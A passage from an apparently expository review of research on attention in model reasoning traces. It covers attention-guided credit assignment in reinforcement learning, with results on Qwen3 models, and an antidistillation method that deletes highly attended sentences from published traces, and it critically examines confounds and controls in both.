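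Here $\bar A^{\text{loc}}_{ts}$ is the average weight in those heads, and $W$ is 10, so a token more than ten places back counts as ten places back. A token that gives half its attention to the previous token and half to one 50 places back has a WAAD of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. WAAD tends to peak at the start of a phrase and drop right after, so the method gives extra credit to tokens where WAAD changes most. A combined version uses both measures and moves part of an attended token's credit to the token that introduced its phrase.

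The first three results columns are averages over five mathematics tests. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. The entropy version gives extra credit where the model is most uncertain about the next token.

| Extra credit for | Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | Qwen3-4B, 8,192 tokens | Countdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No tokens (GRPO) | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 | 52.6 |
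| Random tokens | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 | 55.0 |
| High entropy | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 57.7 |
| Large change in WAAD | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 | 59.9 |
| High FAI | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 60.4 |
| WAAD and FAI combined | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 63.1 |

Assigning extra credit by FAI beat assigning it at random by 1.1 to 2.5 points in mathematics and by 5.4 points on Countdown. It beat assigning credit by entropy by 1.0 to 2.7 points. Giving the extra credit to the 40 per cent of tokens with the lowest FAI reduced the 8B model's average from 39.4 to 33.1, whereas giving it to random tokens hardly changed the average. This is good evidence that FAI separates more useful tokens from less useful ones.

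The size of the gains is less certain because it depends on the settings. In the 8B model, the combined method scored 43.2 with the top 40 per cent of tokens, but 40.6 with the top 20 per cent and 40.2 with the top 60 per cent. The researchers compared these settings on the same tests they used to report the gains, so part of the advantage may come from tuning the settings to those tests.

They also tested influence directly on 70 problems by replacing single tokens and letting the model continue. Replacing a high-FAI token left less overlap between the new and original continuations than replacing a low-FAI token (0.534 against 0.631, where 1 means the same set of content words). However, high-FAI tokens may more often be numbers or technical terms, and changing a number alters a solution more than changing "the" does. Comparing high-FAI and low-FAI tokens of the same kind, such as numbers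 with numbers, would show how much attention adds. The same control would help in the training experiment.

These gains support using attention as a guide to where extra credit helps learning, though the paper does not treat attention as a complete causal account. They are only indirect evidence about broadcasting sentences, because FAI and the vertical attention score cover different ranges. At about 29 tokens per sentence, the average in *Thought Anchors*, FAI covers roughly the next three and a half sentences, while the vertical attention score starts at the fourth sentence ahead. The choice of heads seems to matter less, since FAI peaks calculated from receiver heads and far-looking heads coincided 61 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent by chance.

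### Deleting attended sentences from published traces

When a company publishes its model's traces, competitors can use them for distillation. Antidistillation methods alter the traces so that people can still follow them but a student model learns less from them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* does this by deleting sentences from the finished traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

Its broadcasting score is the receiver-head score under another name, but it selects the heads slightly differently. Before calculating kurtosis, it subtracts the average vertical attention scores of all heads, $\bar V$, from those of each head:

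$$K_h=\text{kurtosis}\left(V^h-\bar V\right)$$

A head therefore ranks highly only if its peaks stand out from the pattern that all heads share. This should reduce the effect of sentence position and length on the choice of heads. But the broadcasting score uses the original values, so position and length can still affect which sentences score highly.

The paper also examined whether a student inherits the teacher's anchors. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, and the teacher processed the same MATH traces, and each model's receiver heads scored the sentences. The two models' rankings correlated at .70 before the student trained on the teacher's traces and at .78 afterwards. The number of sentences shared by their top fives rose from about 2.5 to 2.9. Distillation increased the agreement, but most of it existed beforehand, and some of that earlier agreement may reflect sentence position and length.

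The researchers labelled the ten highest-scoring sentences in each of 50 MATH traces and 50 traces on general knowledge questions. Active computation was the most common category, which seems to contradict *Thought Anchors*, which found that computations receive little attention. But the labels came from keywords such as "wait" and "alternatively", and any sentence without a keyword counted as active computation. Computations are also the most common kind of sentence overall, so a fair comparison would divide each category's share of the top-ten sentences by its share of all sentences.

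The deletion method removes doubts first, then plans, then checks, and uses the attention-based broadcasting score only to order sentences within each category. It never deletes the problem setup or the final answer. Ten deletions removed about 283 of 1,307 tokens from an average MATH trace, which suggests that the trace has about 46 sentences. If the categories were as common as in *Thought Anchors*, such a trace would contain about six doubts and seven plans. A budget of 15 deletions would remove all of them, whatever their broadcasting scores.

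On MATH, two students, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 1B, learned less as the number of deletions increased. Llama-3.2-1B, which was already weak, showed no meaningful drop. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, deletion did not reduce student accuracy. Some of the loss on MATH may come from general damage to the text. With 30 deletions, the average rating that a language model judge gave the traces fell from 4.62 to 2.56 out of 5.

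The paper reports that deleting random sentences harmed Llama-3.2-3B substantially less than deleting the sentences its method selected. This result supports the method as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of category. An experiment could isolate the effect of attention by deleting the most attended doubts, plans and checks in one condition, and the same number from each category at random in another.

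Even a clear advantage for attention in that test would be evidence only about what a student learns from the text, because the method deleted sentences after the teacher had reached its answer. The teacher's accuracy therefore stayed at 54.7 per cent however many sentences the method removed. To find out whether those sentences influenced the teacher, researchers would have to intervene while it was still writing.
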